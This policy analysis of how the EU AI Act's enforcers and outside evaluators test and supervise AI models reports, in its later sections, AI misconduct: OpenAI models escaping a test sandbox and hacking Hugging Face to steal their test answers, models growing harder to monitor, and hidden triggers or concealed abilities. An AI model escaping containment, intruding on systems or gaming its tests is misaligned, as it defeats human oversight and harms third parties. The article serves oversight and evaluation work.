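I doubt the test will settle much. Few systems will go through the procedure, and their developers are mostly large companies that build their own models, so they are hard to compare with other providers. The notified body may also hope to sell the same company other certificates, so it has a reason to stay on good terms. The Commission could make the results more useful by choosing the notified body at random from those qualified and publishing how many systems each one refused.

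A central pool would also remove the direct payment. Providers would pay the authority according to a published scale, and the authority would pay the assessors. The fee would be hard to set. A system for sorting photographs by age takes much less work to assess than emotion recognition built on a general-purpose model, so a single rate would be too high for one and too low for the other. A fixed fee would also reward assessors for doing as little as possible, unless someone checked the quality of their work.

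A cheaper option would be for the Commission to publish the number of applications, refusals, withdrawn applications and certificates issued with conditions for each notified body, which it could do without revealing trade secrets. If one body approved nearly everything and often took on developers who had withdrawn an application elsewhere, its notifying authority would know to examine it more closely. A low refusal rate alone would not prove that a body was lax, since good developers may prefer that body or it may help applicants find their mistakes early.

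Re-testing a sample of certified systems seems the best first step, because it would also show whether the more disruptive remedies are necessary. Suppose a notified body issues 30 certificates a year, six of which it should have refused. If an independent laboratory re-tests three at random each year, its chance of picking at least one wrongly certified system is about 50% in one year and about 75% over two. These odds are useful only if the laboratory recognises a bad system when it tests one, which again depends on the standards.

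Part of this is possible under current law. A notifying authority can demand all of a notified body's relevant documents, including those it received from the developer, and have other experts review a random selection. The notifying authority would probably need the developer's agreement or help from the market surveillance authority to run the software, because the Act does not expressly entitle notifying authorities to test certified systems. Notified bodies could make such tests easier by keeping a copy of each certified version and its test images, or by requiring the developer to keep them.

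## How does the AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models?

The AI Office questions the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, and it can test a model itself if their answers are insufficient. It does not approve models before release. No notified body certifies these models either. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise them, and the codes in Annex XIV cover only AI systems, so a member state could not designate a certifier for models.

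### What takes the place of a certificate

An assessor can judge whether face-recognition software for a stadium is accurate enough for that single purpose. A general-purpose model may translate contracts, write poems and find security holes in software. Users often discover abilities that its developer never tested, so a certificate issued at release would soon be a poor guide to the model's risks.

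The Act instead gives providers of the most advanced models duties that continue after release. They must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, so the AI Office should hear about it before the public does.

Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice and Meta has not. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other providers to expect more requests for information, which gives the voluntary code some force.

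Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, as the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor explains.

### From a conversation to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start by talking to providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first choice and says the Commission may use formal powers if these are not enough. In a conversation, staff can ask an engineer why a test was done a certain way, which takes much longer by letter. However, the talks leave no public record, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office persuaded a company to change anything.

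| Step | When the AI Office may take it | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Technical dialogue | At any time | Nothing |
| Information request (Article 91) | When it needs documents or information to assess compliance, or the scientific panel needs them for its work | Correct and complete answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the requested information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model |
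| Measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate; for risk reduction, only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern | Compliance, risk reduction, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | When a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or refuses information, access or a measure | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

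The AI Office can evaluate a model for systemic risk without first sending an information request, and it can propose a fine for an unanswered request without testing the model. But it must evaluate a model before it can order the provider to reduce a systemic risk under Article 93, so it cannot give that order if it lacks the people or equipment for the evaluation.

Article 93 attaches no such condition to withdrawing a model, even though withdrawal is more drastic. A court would probably still expect evidence at least as strong. The provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a formal dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and close the matter.

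Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that refuse information or access, but that figure seems to come from Article 99, which covers AI systems. Article 101 sets a single maximum for all breaches by model providers, so a company can't lower its maximum fine by withholding information about a problem.

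Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026. The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight.

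This emergency power may not survive a challenge in court. The Act's articles on models authorise the Commission to set out arrangements and safeguards for its proceedings but do not mention interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a new power. This argument does not arise under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because its text provides for interim measures.

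### What can the evaluators see?

The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it can then request access to the model through an API (an interface through which other programs use the model) or by further technical means, including source code.

Under the procedural rules, evaluators may get the model's weights (its learned parameters), access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it is running. They may get as much access as the provider's own employees, or more. A notified body gets this kind of access only as a last resort, but for a general-purpose model the access only has to suit the purpose of the evaluation.

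Suppose a provider reports that its model cannot break into a company network unaided. The AI Office asks for the test results and finds that the testers let the model try each task only once. If the model succeeds in 5% of attempts, a single attempt will usually fail, but the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 92%. The AI Office could repeat the test with many more attempts. Safety filters on the public interface might block every request, so the AI Office would need a version without them to find out what an attacker could do after getting round them.

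Such a test can take thousands of runs, and a provider could obstruct it by supplying slow access. The Commission may therefore set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. It may also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train its next model on the answers.

AI Office staff can evaluate a model themselves, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can choose these experts from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. Unlike a company that hires a notified body, the provider does not choose its evaluator. The provider may object that an expert is not independent, but it cannot veto the appointment.

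When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before. These rules do not automatically exclude an expert who worked for a provider ten months earlier. A strict reading would shrink an already small pool, because many of the people who can test the most advanced models learned to do so under contract to the models' developers.

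### The scientific panel

The panel can issue a "qualified alert" to prompt the AI Office to evaluate a model. It may do so if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must name a contact point for the provider and set out the facts and reasons behind it. The AI Office can then request information, evaluate the model or require measures, but it does not have to. It can also start an evaluation without an alert.

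*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, currently 31 of 60, to send an alert to the AI Office. The panel can also ask the AI Office to obtain information from a provider. One member, acting as rapporteur, makes the request with the support of at least a third of the panel, and the AI Office may refuse requests it finds unnecessary or disproportionate. The panel therefore partly depends on the AI Office for the evidence it needs to issue an alert.

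At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no country in that group may have more than three. Most members work in academia, according to the European Commission, which lists them all by name. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is also a member.

The ban on contracts with providers covers only contracts that could affect a panel member's independence. It applies to members' own contracts, and it is unclear whether it excludes a researcher whose employer tests models for a provider. The independence test for experts who carry out evaluations is broader, because it also covers shared management and resources. Panel members must also publish declarations of interest, including relevant circumstances of close family members.

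These safeguards protect the panel better from companies than from the Commission. The Commission appoints the members and assigns most of their tasks, and the AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the rules provide for payment only for tasks the AI Office has requested. The panel must normally publish its opinions, though it can withhold anything that would disclose trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is vague enough to allow the panel to withhold an opinion that would embarrass a European company.

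### Stronger powers over certain AI systems

Some of the AI Office's powers over the AI systems it supervises, such as ChatGPT, go further than its powers over models. The European Union set out these broader powers in Articles 75 to 75d, which it amended or added in July 2026.

The clearest difference is that the AI Office can inspect premises. If it is investigating a chatbot, its officials may enter the company's offices in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, they can call on national authorities and, if necessary, the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not question whether it is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision is legal.

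The AI Office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance. It can also order a company to keep documents and explain how a system works.

Like a model provider, the company can offer commitments. If a chatbot does not tell people they are talking to a machine, its developer might promise to add a notice by a certain date. The AI Office can make the promise binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks the promise or has supplied misleading information, or if the facts change. It can also impose a periodic penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day.

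Ordinary fines for systems follow Article 99 and can reach 7% of turnover for banned practices, more than twice the maximum for models. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, including the company's name and any penalty. Until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, it can use these powers mainly to enforce the bans and the transparency duties.

Articles 91 to 93 contain no similar power to enter premises for an investigation into a model. The AI Office could find useful evidence while inspecting a chatbot, and Article 75a limits the use of such evidence to the purposes of the AI Act, which include the rules on models. But the right of entry applies only within the EU, and most of the leading developers do much of their research in the United States.

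### What has the AI Office done so far?

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on providers to give it access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model that year, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In June, Commissioner Virkkunen said that access would become mandatory in August where necessary (Pisonero Hernández, Agence Europe).

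*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, the AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

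Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", but a model provider that ignored it would risk a fine, because Article 91 has no voluntary requests. The title could mislead a company that knows other EU law. When the AI Office investigates an AI system, a company can ignore a simple request, although any answer it gives must be correct.

The AI Office then turned to incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Officials said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to a report carried by Euronext. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report, which the Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or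 recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office sent the two companies formal requests after finding the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions cover external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape from. According to Uuk, the second round, in November, also included questions about the incidents' effects in the EU and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

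Both companies had answered both rounds by 24 November. Ten days later, according to the Taiwanese news article *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against them and would decide in December or January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not found an infringement, imposed a fine or announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92.

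Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine, but they would not give the AI Office any new way to examine a model, because it can already use all its investigative powers without them. For these incidents, evaluating the model might not be enough. An evaluation could show how readily a model tries to escape from a test environment. Information requests are useful here because the AI Office would need to see the company's records and talk to its engineers to find out why the environment failed to contain the model.

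The AI Office has moved at a reasonable pace. Christoph compares it with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened its first case under that act, against X, within months but imposed no fines in the first year. He notes that the team enforcing that act had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience with competition cases.

### Models that escape before release

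In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, escaped a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. They did this to steal the hidden answers to their own test, according to The Next Web.

It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers such an incident. Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place models on the EU market, and exempts research, testing and development before then. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. A Commission official accepts that the Commission cannot enforce the Act during testing,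 but argues that it can once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. Both spoke to Euronews, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

The official's argument is weak as it stands. Under Article 2, the Act's scope depends on whether the provider has placed the model on the market, and breaking into a company with European customers is not the same as offering those customers a model.

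Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. If a provider already has an advanced model on the EU market, the AI Office can ask whether the provider took escapes during testing seriously in its risk assessment. Bloomberg also suggested that the research exemption might not protect the two companies if the Commission treats the incidents as failures of risk assessment. The argument is strongest if the model was already on the market when the company tested it again, and weakest for a research model that the company never releases.

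Even if the Commission wins this argument, it will do so after an accident has happened. The AI Office still has no clear right to examine a model before release, when the developer could fix a dangerous fault before anyone outside the company was exposed to it. A model that a company uses only internally might never come under the AI Office's supervision, however capable it is. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by letting the AI Office request access as soon as a provider must notify it of a new model, a duty that already begins during development.

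### Is the AI Office independent enough?

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes AI. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for enforcing the Act, presented a strategy in October 2025 to spread AI through European industry and make companies more competitive (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*). The AI Office itself has invited European AI providers to present their products to a network of innovation hubs. It could therefore end up investigating a European developer that is also its partner in a programme.

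The Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy, and most of the leading model developers are American. It might delay a fine against OpenAI to protect a trade deal with Washington. It also needs American support for the global agreement on AI that it is seeking. The Commission could also be biased in the other direction and treat American companies more strictly than their European competitors. Fortune (2026) places the AI Office's new enforcement team within a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition.

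The AI Office's record does not yet show bias in either direction. It sent its first requests to companies on three continents, and it had an obvious reason to question OpenAI and Anthropic further. But requests for information take little effort and cause little diplomatic trouble. Deciding whether to fine a company or take its model off the market will be a harder test of the AI Office's impartiality.

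A separate agency could have a director whom the Commission could not instruct or easily dismiss. It would also need a secure budget, since a commissioner who cannot give it orders might still cut its funding. EU case law limits how much discretion lawmakers can give to agencies, so the Commission might have to keep the final decision on fines and withdrawals. The EU already regulates medicines this way. The European Medicines Agency assesses a drug, and the Commission authorises it. If the Commission went against the agency's scientific advice, it would have to do so in public.

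Speed is a good reason to keep the AI Office in the Commission. An independent agency would take years to set up and would have to hire from the same small group of experts, while the Commission can already investigate large technology companies. The Commission also supervises the biggest online platforms, so it can examine a model, the chatbot built on it and the platform that offers the chatbot together. Data protection offers supporters of the present design a weaker argument. That law is enforced by 27 national authorities, and Christoph notes that some have had too few resources or applied it inconsistently. This is a good argument for a single European supervisor, but an independent agency could also fill that role.

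Court review is another safeguard. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and the Commission must let a company see the evidence and reply before fining it. This protects providers well against an overzealous or politically motivated regulator. It does much less about a regulator that is too lenient, because a decision not to evaluate a model usually produces no fine or order to challenge. Companies that build products on a model have a small advantage over members of the public, because the rules give only the companies a right to be heard before the Commission drops formal proceedings that their complaint led to.

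The Commission could reduce this imbalance without waiting for a new agency. It could publish a summary of each model evaluation and respond to every alert from the scientific panel within a fixed period, explaining what it will do and why. Trade secrets and details useful to attackers could stay confidential. If the Commission decided to spare a company for the sake of a trade deal, it would at least have to give a technical reason that the panel's 60 experts could dispute.

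## Who may evaluate a model for its developer?

A developer that has signed the Code of Practice normally needs an independent external evaluator before it releases a model with systemic risk. The developer chooses the evaluator and does not need any authority's approval. The AI Office has proposed a way to score evaluators on skill and independence, but the proposal is not binding.

### When the Code requires an outsider

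Article 55 of the Act requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. The provider may run these tests itself, and the Act's preamble allows either internal or independent external testing.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter goes further by requiring signatories to write a safety framework before release and keep monitoring risks afterwards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Independent external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies.

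One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one with regard to the risk in question. The older model must have gone through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared, and the provider must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not score materially higher on relevant quick benchmarks, create new ways to cause harm or differ in any other known way that would foreseeably raise the risk. A cheaper version of a chatbot model that does slightly worse on every hacking test would probably qualify for cyber risk. The exception would be doubtful if the provider also let the new version run programs on the user's computer.

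The other exception applies to a provider that searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It may go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The provider judges for itself whether either exception applies, and must justify this in the model report it sends to the AI Office.

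An evaluator is qualified if it has significant expertise in the relevant field and experience of testing models, keeps information secure, and has agreed to protect trade secrets. The provider must give it adequate access, information, time and other resources such as computing power. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The provider may not record or analyse the evaluator's test runs without permission.

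After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, again unless the model is similarly safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the disclosure rules, and can delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

Most leading developers, including Microsoft, signed the whole Code, but xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which did not sign, has to show by other means that it complies with Article 55, and it could argue that its own tests are enough.

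### The proposed scores

The Code leaves open, for example, how much experience is "significant" and whether an evaluator that earns half its income from one developer is still independent. At an October 2024 workshop that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy helped to organise, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI had already pointed out that there was no clear framework for showing which evaluators were trustworthy, and in which areas.

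The AI Office's proposal would score evaluators on qualification and independence. The Office presented it at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Of the 20 organisations the Office had selected, 19 took part, and it published a report on the discussion on 21 October, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

To qualify, an evaluator should know the relevant field and have the skills to test a model for systemic risk. A virologist may know which steps in growing a virus defeat most beginners but not how to get a model's best answers about them. A machine-learning engineer may be able to get those answers without knowing which steps to ask about.

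To be independent, an evaluator should be free from the provider's financial, managerial and operational influence. A large shareholding would be an obvious financial tie, and a shared director would be a managerial one. Operational influence is harder to define because a provider that supplies the model, computers and office can affect the tests without owning any part of the evaluator.

Participants received the proposal well overall but asked for clearer scoring and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in its report, which sets out its current views and may change as the field develops. The report is not binding, but the AI Office also checks whether providers comply with the Act, so a provider that hired a poorly scored evaluator should expect questions.

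The scores would apply only to evaluators that providers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded the requirements for the scientific panel and for experts appointed to test models for the Commission. According to the call, the AI Office selected participants for their experience in evaluating such models or their writing on the subject. Some of the organisations that commented on the criteria will therefore probably be scored on them. Probably few others could have given useful advice, but small newcomers have different interests from established evaluators, especially on how much a long track record should count.

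Strict criteria could also lead to more models being released without outside evaluation. If very few evaluators score well enough, more providers can claim that they searched and found none. The AI Office could reduce this risk by publishing a list of evaluators that meet the criteria, which would make that claim harder to defend.

### What different levels of access reveal

The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access and match each, by their own interpretation, to a standard mentioned in the Code.

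| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it adds | Security cost | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | Questions and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; minimal information | Finds dangerous abilities and ways round the safeguards | Low, but a version without safety filters could be misused | "Best practice" |
| Grey box | Some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word; substantial information | More precise measurements and better-targeted tests | Internal data can reveal the model's size and design | "State of the art" |
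| White box | All internal data and the ability to retrain the model; comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate assessment, including of hidden abilities | Theft of the model, tampering, leaked ways round the safeguards | "More innovative" |

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can calculate the probability of that exact answer, but only if they know its wording.

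White-box access helps an evaluator check whether a model that seems unable to do a task actually lacks the ability. The evaluator can retrain the model briefly on a few examples of the task, and if its performance then jumps, it probably already had the ability. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists other tests that need internal data, such as looking for a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave, or removing a concept from its internal calculations to see whether its answers change.

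Outside evaluators need documents as well as access to the model, because they cannot interpret a developer's test results without knowing how the developer ran the tests. Charnock and colleagues treat this information, and the time allowed for testing, as separate from access to the model. They note that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code's 20 business days are about four weeks.

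Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. But many minor updates would count as similarly safe and need no external evaluator. If providers use that exception, the models that still need external evaluation will mostly require deeper access.

Outside evaluators can create security risks. Those who work for several developers, for example, can carry know-how from one to another, even without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and supervised reading rooms, can probably deal with such risks. Developers can also let evaluators test a model's internals through an interface that never gives them a copy. The comparison with other industries is only partly reassuring, because someone who steals a model can copy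 it endlessly and nobody can take it back. Tlaie works for Pour Demain, a group campaigning for stricter enforcement of the Act, and Farrell worked there when they wrote their paper.

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought that evaluations on the developer's premises were the best format but not yet feasible. Developers have since started to allow them.

### What evaluators received in 2026

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, spent one month assessing the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, which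 could then decide what non-public evidence METR might publish but had no editorial control. METR added that, except where the report said so, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

METR had much deeper access for its next large assessment, and the result was much less open. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October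 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the text, and its reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the removals, so readers know what METR concluded and that they cannot check most of its reasons.

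METR's access to the unredacted report still revealed doubts that outsiders would have missed. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company considered it plausible in the unredacted report that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

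In November, OpenAI took on four outside assessors, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

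Transluce published its terms in more detail. They can be compared with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity.

| Minimum in the letter | Terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* |
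|---|---|
| No reward that depends on the findings and no other significant business with the developer | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace |
| The same access as the developer's highly privileged employees | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Full editorial control; removals only for a limited time and on limited grounds | Editorial control, but OpenAI can ask for the removal of any non-public information, and no results on internal-only models may be published |
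| Direct contact with the board | A board committee receives the full report, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | None announced |

OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while it writes up the first.

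*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for security holes, because publishing a working attack would help criminals. An assessor who finds that a company misread its own test results has much less reason to wait.

### Do evaluators depend too much on developers?

A notified body that displeases its client may lose fees. METR and Transluce took no fee for these assessments, but an external evaluator that displeases a developer may lose access to its models and have little left to evaluate. A new client might replace a notified body's lost fees, but a rival laboratory cannot replace the lost access, because only the developer can grant access to its unreleased models.

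The evaluators' own rules do little about this. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the standard. It covers whether any evaluator works for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether one did so recently or is about to. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment there, and the answer on the form was still "No". A contributor to METR's report on the four companies had recently left OpenAI, and the form did not mention this either.

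The standard forbids a developer from controlling its evaluator but does not forbid the developer's competitors from doing so. The evaluator only has to disclose a competitor's ownership stake. For example, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

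His examples show that close ties exist, but not that they changed a result. METR's record with Anthropic is evidence against such an effect. In a May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the size and wording of the staff survey on which Anthropic relied. Three months later, Anthropic let METR carry out its deepest assessment so far, and METR again disagreed with the company in public.

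This is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and be invited back. It is weaker evidence about evaluators in general, because METR is well known and excluding it would have drawn attention to Anthropic. A small evaluator that lost access after an unfavourable draft might have nothing to publish, so outsiders would never hear of it.

There is also a strong case for using evaluators with close ties to the laboratories. Someone who has trained large models knows which test results look suspicious and which questions to ask the engineers. A complete ban on former employees would exclude many of the people best able to find a developer's mistakes, and the remaining evaluators would still depend on the developer for future access to its models.

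Medicine has the same problem and has less drastic solutions. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines may discuss a product even if they have ties to its maker or a competitor, but they may not vote on recommendations about it. By the same logic, a former OpenAI engineer could explain to colleagues how OpenAI's systems work and leave the conclusions to them. Someone discussing a job with the developer should probably stay out of the evaluation until the talks are over.

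The AI Office is considering similar rules. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for an online workshop in January 2027 includes questions about waiting periods between jobs, the rotation of individual evaluators, the grounds on which a provider may remove or delay findings, and who should grade evaluators that work inside a company.

### Scores or accreditation?

As far as the AI Office has announced, the proposed scores for external evaluators would not involve the regular checks that accreditation does. A provider may also hire an evaluator that no authority has examined, whereas an authority must examine notified bodies.

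The difference is partly justified. A notified body can stop a product from being sold by refusing a certificate, whereas an external evaluator only gives its opinion and the developer decides whether to release the model. Accreditation also works best where methods are stable. A laboratory that measures lead in toys can follow the same procedure for years, but a test that was hard for models in spring may be useless by autumn. An accreditation standard that took three years to write would therefore describe tests that were no longer in use.

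Some still want something closer to accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Tlaie and Farrell suggested that national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, could certify or accredit evaluators. An official seal carries a risk, because a developer can point to it when something goes wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

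A clearinghouse would remove the evaluators' worries about money but not about access, because it could not make a developer open its models to them. In the EU, the AI Office can require access when it evaluates a model itself, and it could use that power if a developer shut out an evaluator without good reason.

The AI Office could set firm limits on shareholdings, past contracts and job offers before testing methods settle, because these ties affect an evaluator's independence in the same way whatever the test. It could then revise the scores for skill every year. For the limits, it could start from the rules for experts whom the Commission appoints, which cover contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Applying the same minimum to evaluators that developers choose would close part of the gap in AEF-1, though a limit on job negotiations would also be needed.

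## What do AI safety institutes add?

AI safety institutes can test a model before its release, often with help from government security experts. They are funded by public money instead of client fees. However, the AI Act assigns them no tasks, and they get access to unreleased models only if the developer agrees.

### A small role in the Code of Practice

The institutes appear in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Before releasing a model, a signatory must list the systemic risks the model could pose, taking account of information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The chapter's example of such an initiative is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since changed its name.

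It is unclear whether the AI Office has endorsed the network. If it has, signatories must consider the network's warnings when they draw up the list, but they do not have to agree with those warnings or let an institute test the model.

An institute can also influence a release through its government. Signatories must describe in their safety frameworks whether government input affects their release decisions, and by what process. Their model reports must also state whether such input informed the decision about that model. If a warning from the British institute led OpenAI to change its release plans, the AI Office should therefore learn of it from the model report. A developer that does not consider government input can comply by saying so.

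Article 56(1) of the Act provides a weaker link to the institutes. It requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it helps draw up codes of practice, and the Code's drafters planned to include the institutes' standards and metrics among those approaches.

### Institutes and regulators

The names of these bodies don't reliably indicate their powers. Spain's AESIA and France's INESIA have similar names, but only AESIA is a regulator.

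| Body | What it is | Main work | Role in enforcing the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI), UK | Research organisation within the British science and technology ministry | Tests advanced models and studies how to test them | None |
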